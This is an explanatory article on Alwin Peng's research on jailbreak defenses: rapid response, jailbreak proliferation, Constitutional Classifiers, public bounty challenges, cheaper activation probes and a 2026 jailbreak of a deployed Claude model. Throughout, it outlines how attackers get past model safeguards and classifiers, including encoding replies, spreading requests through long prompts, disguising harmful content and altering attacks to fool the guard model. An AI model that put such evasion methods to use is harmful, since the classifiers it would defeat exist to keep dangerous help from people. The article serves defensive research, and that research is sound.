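# Alwin Peng's research on rapid response to jailbreaks and on classifier defenses

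## Alwin Peng and the problem of jailbreaks

Alwin Peng is a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. He works on preventing the misuse of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and especially on jailbreaks. These are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards and draw out content it should refuse. He is the lead author of a 2024 paper on responding quickly to new jailbreaks and a co-author of the two papers that describe Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, models that screen what users ask Claude and what Claude answers.

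Peng began the 2024 project as a fellow of MATS, a program that connects new researchers with mentors in AI alignment, governance and security. Its cohorts run for 12 weeks in Berkeley, and some fellows continue for 6 to 12 months in London. MATS lists him as the fellow behind *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024). The paper credits his funding to MATS, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and Anthropic, and already lists an Anthropic affiliation for him. Two of his co-authors, Ethan Perez and Mrinank Sharma, later supervised the classifier work.

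In 2025 Anthropic announced a Safeguards Research Team led by Sharma and named Peng as one of its nine other members. The team studies resistance to jailbreaks, automated attacks to find models' weaknesses, and monitoring for misuse by people and misbehavior by models. Peng was still at Anthropic in January 2026, when *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) listed him and all his coauthors as affiliated with the company.

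Both classifier papers have many authors and include statements of who did what. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) has more than forty authors and lists Peng among the core contributors. He was one of six people who led the training of the classifiers and one of five who led the experiments and analysis. He also helped build the automated evaluations and dashboards for reading their results, and he contributed to the writing. His role was narrower in the second paper, which Cunningham and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Jerry Wei led work on two of its main components, exchange classifiers and two-stage classifiers, with "substantial assistance" from Peng and Zihan Wang.

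Between the two, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues published *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 Anthropic post on detecting jailbreaks with less computation by reusing what the main model already computes. Peng has also worked on attacks. *Trojan-Speak* (2026), on which he is third of five authors, shows that someone who can fine-tune a model (train it further on examples of their choosing) can get past such classifiers with little loss of the model's ability. He is also the last of six authors on a 2025 study by Xiao, Killian and colleagues of AI agents that exploit smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. MATS names Alan Chan as that project's mentor.

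The public knows Peng's views through these joint works. Sharma wrote most of the 2026 classifier paper, for instance, so its opinions are the group's and can't safely be attributed to Peng.

### Why a universal jailbreak matters more than one bad answer

Language models learn from large amounts of text, some of it dangerous, and their developers then try to stop them from passing on the dangerous parts. Jailbreaks exploit gaps in these safeguards. Some put the request in a role-playing scenario, some write it in a code, and others approach the forbidden subject gradually over many turns. Most jailbreaks that work at all work on only some questions.

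A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a domain. Sharma and colleagues built their whole defense around universal jailbreaks because they worry about a person without expert training who wants to make a chemical or biological weapon. Such a person can't check whether an answer is right, so the answers have to be reliable. The person also needs help with nearly all of the many steps in the process, and needs specific instructions rather than textbook knowledge. A universal jailbreak provides all of this at once, in effect turning a guarded model into an unguarded one.

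They illustrate the point with a simple model in which a process has *N* steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, and otherwise gets only partial information. The 60% comes from their most successful tester, who got answers to six of ten questions. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting a detailed answer at every step is 0.6^*N*, which is about 0.6% for ten steps and 0.004% for twenty. An attacker with a 99% chance at each step would get through all twenty about 82% of the time.

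This result depends heavily on the independence assumption, though. A trick that succeeds on the third step will often succeed on the fourth, since the questions are similar, and attackers can try again after a failure. Sharma and colleagues call the model illustrative, which seems right. It explains why a partial jailbreak might be far less useful than a universal one, but the size of the gap is unknown.

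The argument also holds only if causing the harm takes many answers. Peng and colleagues raise the possibility that a single malicious output could directly cause substantial harm. For harms like that, defending against universal jailbreaks is not enough.

How a company classifies a jailbreak can also have political consequences. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted in June 2026 that Anthropic still maintained nobody had found a universal jailbreak against its Claude Mythos model. The company described the jailbreak that had prompted a response from the US government as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Both statements can be true, and a narrow jailbreak was evidently enough to alarm officials.

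### Safety training and separate guards

Developers can build a safeguard into the model, as with safety training, or place it beside the model. In safety training, people or other AI systems rate a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give answers that score well, including refusals of harmful requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), its summary of the first classifier paper, Anthropic gives the example of training Claude to refuse questions about producing biological or chemical weapons, and acknowledges that models remain vulnerable after such training.

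In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues collected successful jailbreaks and trained the model to refuse them. The refusals did not reliably carry over, for example from ordinary text to computer code, so they turned to classifiers.

A classifier, in this setting, is a second model that labels text as harmful or harmless. It leaves the main model as it is and blocks material going in or coming out. The classifiers in Peng's work differ in what they get to see:

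- An input classifier judges the user's prompt alone, before the main model replies.
- An output classifier judges the reply alone. In Anthropic's version it updates its score with each token (a word or piece of a word), so the system can cut a reply off partway through.
- An exchange classifier judges the reply together with the prompt that led to it.

The exchange classifier exists because the other two can miss some attacks. An attacker can scatter a request through a long, innocent-looking prompt, which makes it hard for an input classifier to spot. An attacker can also tell the model to reply in code. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who had the model replace the names of sensitive chemicals with harmless words, so that the reply looked innocent to a classifier that had not seen the prompt.

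The 2025 post by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues argues against training the main model to do the screening itself, because the extra training might damage the model's other abilities, would further complicate an already complicated training process, and would leave the developer less free to patch the safeguard later. A separate guard avoids these problems but has to run alongside the main model, which adds to the cost. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the cost of running the system by roughly 25%. Anthropic uses both kinds of safeguard, reasoning that if an attack gets past one layer, another may catch it.

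### Two numbers, and why each needs the other

Researchers score a jailbreak defense on its attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that draw out harmful content, and its refusal rate, the share of requests it blocks. The refusal rate on harmless requests measures how often the defense wrongly blocks ordinary users, who Anthropic says are frustrated when their benign questions go unanswered.

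Either number is easy to perfect if the other doesn't matter. For example, a hypothetical chatbot might receive 100 attacks and 10,000 harmless requests in a day, with 60 of the attacks succeeding if it had no defenses.

| Guard | Successful attacks | Attack success rate | Harmless requests blocked | Refusal rate on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks everything | 0 | 0% | 10,000 | 100% |
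| Blocks nothing | 60 | 60% | 0 | 0% |
| Blocks selectively | 3 | 3% | 50 | 0.5% |

The first guard stops every attack but makes the product unusable. The second never blocks a harmless request, but it doesn't stop any attacks either. Only the third is useful, and how useful depends on the mix of traffic. In this example, it stops 57 attacks and wrongly blocks 50 harmless requests. If harmless traffic grows a hundredfold while the attacks stay the same, it wrongly blocks 5,000 requests to stop the same 57 attacks. Harmful requests are a tiny part of real traffic, so developers work to cut the rate of wrongly blocked requests by even fractions of a percent.

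Anthropic ran into this problem in its own work. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues first tested against outside attackers held up well, but it would have refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. They called that rate impractical and built a later version that raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points.

A classifier gives each text a score, and the system blocks any text that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more innocent requests. Anyone can therefore reduce a defense's attack success rate without making the classifier better at telling attacks from innocent requests. To rule this out, researchers hold the refusal rate fixed when they compare attack success rates. When Peng and colleagues retrained a classifier on new jailbreaks, they reset its threshold so that the system would refuse as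 often as it had before. Cunningham and colleagues set several of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of requests from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and then compared how well each resisted attack.

Both rates also depend on how researchers set up the test. The attack success rate depends on what counts as success. In the red-teaming test of their prototype, Sharma and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it scored at least half as well as a typical answer from a model without safeguards. The refusal rate depends on which harmless requests the test includes. The WildChat requests that Peng and colleagues used had already passed through filters for inappropriate content, which probably removed many of the borderline cases that are hardest for a guard to classify. Sharma and colleagues found that their improved classifiers raised refusals more noticeably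 on chemistry questions, so a chemistry student would have seen a larger increase than the 0.38-point average.

The choice of attacks matters most of all. A defense can do very well against a fixed list of known jailbreaks but fail against a person who studies it and adapts. Developers therefore use red teaming, in which people attack a system on its developer's behalf to find weaknesses. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes it as a kind of stress test that often draws on outside security researchers. In their 2025 post on cheaper classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that they had not red-teamed the new classifiers. Their test set included prompts from human attackers, but those people had been attacking other classifiers, and they warn readers against taking the results at face value until someone attacks the new ones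 directly.

### A decade of broken defenses

That caution comes from a long run of failures in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images. Researchers there found that tiny changes to a picture, often too small for a person to notice, could make an image classifier mistake one object for another. Many groups published defenses, and other groups broke them. Peng and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini and two co-authors for the observation that the winning attacks were often older than the defenses they defeated. The attackers only had to tune a known method to the new target. So the original tests had been too easy, and the defenders could in principle have found the weakness themselves before publishing. Peng and colleagues also quote Carlini's verdict, from a 2024 talk, that a decade of work and thousands of papers had brought "limited progress".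 (Carlini later became one of Peng's co-authors on the smart contract study.)

They feared that language models were heading the same way. Their main example is representation rerouting, a 2024 method by Andy Zou and colleagues that alters a model's internals to remove its ability to produce harmful output. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the method made models substantially more robust, but write that people publicly broke defenses this strong within hours of release.

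How much this history proves depends on what "broken" means. Peng and colleagues don't count how many language-model defenses have failed, and one public success against a safeguard is far from a universal jailbreak. A defense that someone breaks in an afternoon may still stop most of the people who try. But their argument rests only on the weaker claim that a determined attacker will eventually find some way through, and the record in computer vision is hard to dismiss as evidence for that. Cunningham and colleagues, including Peng, still wrote in 2026 that no defense is perfectly robust.

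A published defense in computer vision stayed unchanged while other researchers looked for ways to break it. Peng and colleagues call this kind of safeguard static, meaning it is built to resist every attack and is not updated as new attacks appear. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers has an advantage because it can monitor incoming prompts and change its safeguards the same day. In the 2024 paper, Peng and colleagues study how much protection a developer could get from that advantage after seeing only a few examples of a new attack.

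## The 2024 proposal to answer jailbreaks quickly

Peng and colleagues propose rapid response as an alternative to static defense. They built a benchmark, RapidResponseBench, to test whether a few examples of a new jailbreak are enough to block others like it, and they released its code. The models in the benchmark all date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't measure any current system.

### How RapidResponseBench works

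The benchmark uses six published jailbreaking strategies: PAIR, ReNeLLM, Skeleton Key, many-shot jailbreaking, Crescendo and Cipher. Each represents a determined attacker who has found a new jailbreak. Peng and colleagues applied every strategy to harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, and made three sets of attacks from 100 different requests each. The defender sees examples from only one set. A second set tests the updated defense against the same strategies. The third uses an altered version of each strategy that the defender has never seen, to imitate an attacker who modifies a jailbreak once it stops working.

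Peng and colleagues tested attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral's Mistral-7B-Instruct. Llama-Guard-2, an input classifier from Meta, screened the inputs to each model, and a larger Llama model judged whether an attack had succeeded. In the hardest version of the test, the defense received one successful jailbreak per strategy and updated itself before facing new attacks. The researchers also ran the updated system on harmless WildChat queries to measure how many it refused.

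The unmodified guard blocked every attempt at ordinary many-shot jailbreaking, so the researchers altered the attack to mislead the guard as well. The altered version got through on two of the three targets. The guard is itself a language model, and attackers can manipulate it much as they manipulate the model it protects.

### From one example to a thousand

A single example is very little to train a classifier on, so Peng and colleagues had another model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, summarize the strategy behind each observed jailbreak and write new prompts that applied the strategy to other harmful requests. They called this jailbreak proliferation and generated 1,000 attempts per strategy. Proliferation produces only variations on a known attack, unlike automated red teaming, which looks for new kinds.

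The generated prompts were often poor. In one case the model was supposed to write a request for a weapon and instead asked how to make an emergency warning device from household items. Even so, the collection was good enough to train on. They tested five defenses that use it:

- **Regex filters.** Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a text pattern (a "regular expression") to match each known attack, with up to five tries to get one that catches the attack and spares a set of harmless prompts. The system blocks any prompt that matches any pattern.
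- **A fine-tuned guard.** Llama-Guard-2 gets further training on 5,000 to 6,000 attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts.
- **An embedding classifier.** A small model turns each prompt into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning, and a simple statistical model learns which lists belong to attacks.
- **A few-shot guard.** Llama-Guard-2 gets no new training. For each incoming prompt, the system looks up the five most similar known attacks and shows them to the guard as examples.
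- **A defensive suffix.** Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a short reminder of the target model's principles, which the system adds to the end of prompts that resemble a known attack. The target model then has to do the refusing.

### What the tests found

The fine-tuned guard did best. With one example per strategy, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the known strategies and by 93.6% on the unseen variants, averaged over the target models. The regex filters cut success by more than 93% on known strategies, but lost much more of their effect on the variants than the guard did. All five defenses refused more harmless queries than before, though the fine-tuned guard added very few refusals.

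Proliferation accounts for much of the guard's success. When Peng and colleagues trained the guard on the observed jailbreaks alone, attacks succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over known strategies and variants. With the full 1,000 proliferation attempts per strategy, this fell to about 1.3%. They repeated the data in runs with fewer attempts to keep the training set the same size, so the gain came from more varied data, not longer training. Using a more capable model to generate the data helped less consistently. Switching from the weakest model to the strongest lowered the fine-tuned guard's attack success rate by about 40%, though the rate rose at some steps in between, and made little difference to the other defenses.

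Peng and colleagues don't explain why the fine-tuned guard generalized better than regex. A likely reason is that a regex matches strings of characters, and several of the unseen variants changed the spelling or encoding. A guard trained on a thousand variations can learn what they have in common, and it starts with some ability to recognize harmful requests. The other defenses' results fit this explanation. The few-shot guard, which uses the same language model, also stayed fairly effective on the variants, while the embedding classifier, which relies on a much smaller model, became much less effective.

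### How far to trust the result

The benchmark doesn't test whether a developer can detect jailbreaks. Peng and colleagues assume that a developer can't recognize a harmful answer while the model is writing it but can do so afterwards, perhaps with a slower check that uses more compute. The benchmark therefore gives the defender confirmed jailbreaks, which a real developer would have to find among millions of conversations.

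The low refusal rate is also less impressive than it looks, because they tuned the guard on harmless queries from WildChat and then measured refusals on WildChat. They acknowledge that part of the improvement probably comes from tuning the guard on this kind of query. People at a hospital or a security firm send quite different requests, and the benchmark doesn't measure how often the updated guard would block those.

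The benchmark also doesn't include attacks designed against the updated defense. Its unseen variants are a fixed set, made without reference to what the guard had learned. Peng and colleagues write that an attacker who knew about the response method might design attacks around it, and they leave that for further research. Given the record in computer vision, the lack of such a test is probably the largest gap.

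Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a more realistic test and cites Peng's paper as the source of the method. The company took about 16,000 prompts that human attackers had written against its earlier classifiers and split them by date. Training on proliferated versions of the earlier half cut the attack success rate on the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Unlike the benchmark, this test included attackers who changed their approach as they went along, though they were adapting to the old classifier and never attacked the retrained one. The update also raised the share of harmless questions wrongly flagged in a set of graduate-level biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

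### The case for adapting, and its conditions

Rapid response requires less of a developer than a static defense does. The developer needs to notice an attack and block similar ones before it does much damage, using each new jailbreak as training data. Peng and colleagues argue that rapid response is a more promising goal than perfect robustness.

The proposal depends on three conditions. First, the developer must identify new jailbreaks in time. The researchers hope to encourage this with monitoring and bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws. This works best if most people who discover jailbreaks mean well and use the same methods as those who don't. Second, the developer must respond in time, which requires prepared procedures and a fast way to train, test and release an update. Third, each failure must be fairly low-stakes, so that the developer can fix the problem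 before serious harm builds up.

The number of successful attacks depends on how soon the developer patches a jailbreak and how well the patch works. Suppose attackers try a new jailbreak 100 times a day and half the attempts succeed. If the developer patches it after two days, 100 attempts will have succeeded by then. If the patch cuts the success rate 15-fold, about 3 attempts a day succeed afterwards. If the patch instead comes after *d* days and cuts the success rate by a factor of *k*, the total number of successes over 30 days is 50 × (*d* + (30 − *d*)/*k*).

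| Days before the patch | Cut in success rate | Successes before the patch | Successes after it | Total in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | None | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 15-fold | 100 | 93 | 193 |
| 2 | 240-fold | 100 | 6 | 106 |
| 10 | 240-fold | 500 | 4 | 504 |

Once a patch for a jailbreak is reasonably good, most of the remaining harm comes from the delay before deployment, so a mediocre patch after two days is better than an excellent one after ten. RapidResponseBench measures the quality of the patch but not the delay.

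Rapid response fails if a single success is enough for a catastrophe. Before the patch, about one in two of the attackers' attempts succeeds. If the patch cuts that success rate 15-fold, each attempt still has a one-in-30 chance, and if the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the day's 100 attempts succeeds is about 97%. Even a 240-fold cut leaves a 19% chance each day.

The argument for rapid response depends on how many answers an attacker needs, and over how long. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic assumed that someone trying to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. Anthropic could train a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one or two hours, but releasing it sometimes took days. It expected to fix many vulnerabilities within 1 to 10 days, and predicted that highly effective,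 publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten.

A patch would interrupt a project that needs the model's continued advice. But an attacker can ask dozens of questions in an afternoon, and Anthropic acknowledges that someone might get a detailed plan in one sitting and carry it out later without the model. It considers this less likely than an attacker needing continued advice, and says its protection is weaker against threats where a little help is enough.

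Peng and colleagues also mention that people may try a jailbreak on something minor, such as making the model repeat a swear word, before using it for anything dangerous. That would give the developer an early warning. This behavior seems plausible for hobbyists, but a careful attacker has good reason to avoid such tests.

### Finding jailbreaks in 2026

Anthropic has since worked extensively on identification. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the company has used since June 2026 and announced that October. After Claude replies, a short added instruction prompts it to assess whether the conversation was harmful and how urgently a person should review it. On Claude Fable 5, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the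 high-priority ones.

This is the kind of after-the-fact detection that the 2024 benchmark assumed. Even with a 1% false-positive rate, if one conversation in a thousand were harmful, a million conversations would yield about 780 correct flags and 10,000 false ones. According to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic groups the flags by organization every night and sends accounts with several serious ones to its safety team. If the method had been used to block attacks live, it would have lowered attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because they could see what triggered it and try again.

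O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that a prompt that fools Claude into answering may also fool it into approving the answer. A separate classifier at least isn't part of that conversation. The objection is strongest for the most capable attackers, whom developers most need to catch. O'Shei expects companies to keep independent checks alongside self-assessment.

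Anthropic has also automated the search for jailbreaks. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* reported in October 2026 that an Anthropic system had found weaknesses in its safety classifiers within 48 hours. 凤凰网's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (November 2026) apparently describes the same system, which it calls Anvil. In a bug bounty on biology safeguards, human testers had spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a high-severity jailbreak for one of eight questions. Anvil found more severe jailbreaks than the humans in 23 of 24 test combinations and tied in the other. A developer with such a tool can find many jailbreaks before release, when a delay in patching does no harm. Attackers can presumably build similar tools, which would leave the developer less time to patch jailbreaks after release.

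### The Claude Fable 5 jailbreak

The most prominent test of a quick response came in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. The two share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. On June 12 the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

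Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the Trump administration feared hostile actors could do the same. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1 with a new classifier that, by Anthropic's account, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

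Eighteen days passed between the order and the announcement of the new classifier. Anthropic did not say when it finished the classifier, so the patch may have taken less time. It also did not say who built the classifier or whether they used proliferation, and nothing in its account connects Peng to the work.

The 99% figure resembles Peng's result on known strategies, but Anthropic gave no figure for altered versions of the technique, which were the harder half of the 2024 benchmark. Anthropic also accepted an increase in the rate at which harmless requests are flagged, which Peng and colleagues had tried to hold constant. The increase occurs during routine coding and debugging, and Anthropic did not disclose its size. A less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests, so users get a weaker answer instead of none.

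The shutdown makes the episode a less clear test of rapid response. Nobody could use Fable between June 12 and July 1, so nobody could use the jailbreak on it. This limited the period of exposure to a few days but left users without the product for almost three weeks. Taking a model offline is the fastest way to stop a jailbreak, but a company can't do it for every jailbreak.

The Washington think tank CNAS wrote in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that the order came after Anthropic failed to fix the jailbreak and disable access immediately. Anthropic, however, considered the jailbreak minor. In its tests, several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

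Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed the report at Anthropic's request and said the company was not paying her, went further. Willison quotes her arguing that the researchers had made ordinary defensive requests to repair code and test the repairs, and that removing this ability would make the model worse at fixing bugs. The extra false alarms on coding and debugging suggest she had a point, since a patch works well when attacks look different from normal use, and these looked much like it.

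### Deciding which jailbreaks can wait

The dispute was largely about severity, and the industry had no agreed way to measure it. After the relaunch, Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, developed with partners, that runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). It scores a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
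- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone could find or obtain it

The sum sets a minimum level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity. The scale is a practical version of Peng's low-stakes condition, since it shows which failures can wait for a patch.

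If a jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools provide, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects it. On Anthropic's account of the Fable jailbreak, it too would probably score at or near zero, though the US government evidently saw it differently.

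A scale can't settle such a disagreement if the developer does the scoring. CNAS proposed similar criteria a few days before Anthropic announced its own, but its proposal would have two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported attack and try it on models from across the industry. Both sides would then have the same evidence about what a jailbreak adds, but in the worst cases the developer wouldn't have time to wait for the checks.

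## Constitutional Classifiers and the public challenge to break them

Peng helped train Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic designed to be quick to retrain so that a developer can patch its defenses quickly. Anthropic tested them in three ways, and the results are easy to confuse because the system changed as testing went on.

### From written rules to a trained guard

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary English for what the system should block and allow. In the version for chemical weapons, the blocked categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the allowed ones include listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. Anthropic's shorter example is that the system should allow recipes for mustard but block recipes for mustard gas. The classifiers learn from the allowed categories where harmless chemistry ends, which keeps them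 from refusing too much.

Sharma and colleagues turn these rules into training data in several steps:

1. A model without safety training writes questions in every category, then writes both harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. Automated rewriting translates and paraphrases the examples, or puts them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. A model that has read descriptions of known jailbreaks writes new attacks.
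5. The researchers add a pool of harmless text so that the classifiers also see ordinary requests.

People write the rules, and models use them to produce most of the training examples. A developer can cover a new threat by editing the rules and running the process again, without paying anyone to collect and label examples. Sharma and colleagues adapted their classifiers this way when they noticed weaknesses during development. They expected further testing to expose more vulnerabilities and named Peng's rapid response as one of the defenses that should accompany the classifiers.

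The input classifier is trained to block harmful requests and prompts that set up a private code with the model, since the output classifier might not detect harmful content in a coded reply.

The output classifier has a harder job. Its training labels apply to complete replies, but after every token it has to estimate the probability that the full reply will turn out to be harmful. Once the system stops a reply, it can't undo that decision, so what matters in use is the highest score so far, even if later scores are lower. The training gradually takes this into account:

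score used in training = (1 − ω) × current score + ω × highest score so far

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. Early on, the classifier learns from every token, which keeps the training stable. Later it learns mainly from the highest-scoring token, which matches how the system works in practice.

### The prototype and the bug bounty

Anthropic first tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It invited 405 people through HackerOne to attack the system and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues count 183 participants as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

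The mean estimate of the total effort is 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's abstract gives the cautious end of that range, "over 3,000 hours", but the estimate relies partly on participants' self-reported hours, which may have inflated it.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's, and only nine contained more than six such answers. Some of the higher scores overstated how well the attack worked, because the attacker had reworded a question until it was nearly harmless or had drawn out very long replies that earned points for their length.

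One report initially looked like a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a bug in the software around the output classifier. The bug let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

The prototype's refusal rate of about 44% weakens this result. A usable product couldn't block that much ordinary traffic, so it would have less margin for error.

### The version for real use

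Sharma and colleagues then built a version that was practical for Anthropic to deploy. They trained smaller classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, wrote many more rules about harmless content, reset the thresholds and narrowed the subject to chemical weapons. For the paper, they tested this version only with automated attacks that combined known jailbreaking techniques, including some absent from the training data.

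The classifiers reduced the success rate of these attacks from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased compute use by 23.7% and the refusal rate on Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The researchers measured the change in refusals on 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic says it was not statistically significant.

The bounty result does not show that this second system is robust. The human attackers never tested it, and it had different rules, smaller classifiers and much more permissive thresholds than the one they attacked. The automated attacks are no substitute for human testing, because the researchers generated them in advance and none could adapt to the classifiers' behavior.

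Sharma and colleagues replayed a random 10% of the bounty prompts against several setups. The attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against Claude's safety training alone, 2% with the prototype's input classifier added, and 0.5% with both of its classifiers. A system built with the improved method and the prototype's broader rules stopped even more of the attacks, while refusing about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison may not be representative, because participants had written the prompts to beat the prototype.

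### The public challenge of February 2025

From February 3 to 10, 2025, anyone could try to jailbreak a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers for chemical weapons content. The challenge had eight levels, each with one question, and an automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough to pass. In all, 13,960 people tried the demo. Anthropic's count of 339 participants includes only those who passed at least one level. They spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats.

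Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four teams did in the last two days, and they shared $55,000. Anthropic judged that one team, Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had used a universal jailbreak. Hunter Senft-Grupp's jailbreak was a borderline case because it required feeding the model parts of the last answer and changing the approach for some other questions. Valen Tagliabue, who finished first, and Andres Aldana also got detailed answers to every question, and according to HackerOne they used several separate jailbreaks. The most successful strategies generally disguised harmful material so that the classifiers didn't recognize it.

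It is fair to call this a defeat, because Sharma and colleagues had built the system to prevent universal jailbreaks, and members of the public found one within a week, for a top prize of $20,000. Whoever finds a universal jailbreak can also publish it, and other people can then use it without any skill of their own.

Anthropic reads the result differently. It points out that the grader gave attackers quick feedback, whereas someone making a weapon would have to test an answer by following it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the demo. It says that in real use it could investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and retrain the system once it found a vulnerability. On this view, a defender could have noticed the attackers and responded during the five days without a winner.

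This second reading is plausible, but the challenge is weak evidence for it because nobody patched anything. The retraining test in Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report is better evidence, because an update in that test stopped most of the later attacks. The challenge does show that a developer who relies on such classifiers also needs a way to repair them.

This kind of testing soon became routine at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), an invitation-only bounty ended that May and its participants joined a new one testing the classifiers on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also added other measures alongside the classifiers. More powerful classifiers look for jailbreaks after the fact, and outside firms watch public forums and black markets for signs of them. Some users, whom the company vets by hand, can use models without the blocking.

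### Screening with the model's own activations

The classifiers still required a lot of computation, since a second model had to process everything the first one did. Cunningham and colleagues, with Peng as second author, looked for a more efficient method in their 2025 post. As a language model processes text, it represents each token as long lists of numbers, called activations, which it normally discards after use. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds the results into a single score for how harmful the text appears. This takes little extra computation because the main model has already produced the activations.

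The researchers trained their probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which were requests for information about biological weapons. A probe that averaged the activations over a whole prompt did badly on long inputs, because the harmless text outweighed a short dangerous passage. A better version scored each token, kept a running average that gave the newest token half the weight, and used the highest value that average reached. It performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size and required almost no extra computation.

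Retraining only the last layer of the main model worked better still. This matched a separate classifier that would add about 25% to the computation, for an added cost of perhaps 4%. (The 4% is illustrative, since Anthropic keeps the model's design confidential.)

They also tried screening in two stages, with a cheap classifier that passes only suspicious prompts to an expensive one. If *f* is the share of harmless prompts passed on, the cost per prompt is:

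total cost = cost of first stage + *f* × cost of second stage

Suppose the first stage uses 0.1% as much compute as the main model, the second uses as much as the main model, and 5% of prompts go on to the second stage. The total is 5.1% of the main model's compute, compared with 100% if the second stage checked every prompt. In tests, the best two-stage systems reduced compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. The drawback is that the stronger second stage never checks an attack that the weak first stage misses.

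### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, the 2026 paper, combined these savings with a defense against disguised requests and replies, which the separate input and output classifiers had missed. Such disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tried two of them on Claude Opus 4, and its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The difference worried them because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that weakens the model even less.

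The researchers first replaced the two separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, an input classifier that also processed the reply as it came in, with no special training. It caught more attacks but used 50% more compute than the two it replaced.

To reduce the compute required, they added a first-stage classifier about a third the size of the second. It screened all traffic and passed roughly 10% to the second stage. A false alarm in the first stage only led to this further check, so the small classifier could raise many of them. Together with newer models and engineering improvements, this cut the exchange classifier's compute by a factor of 5.4.

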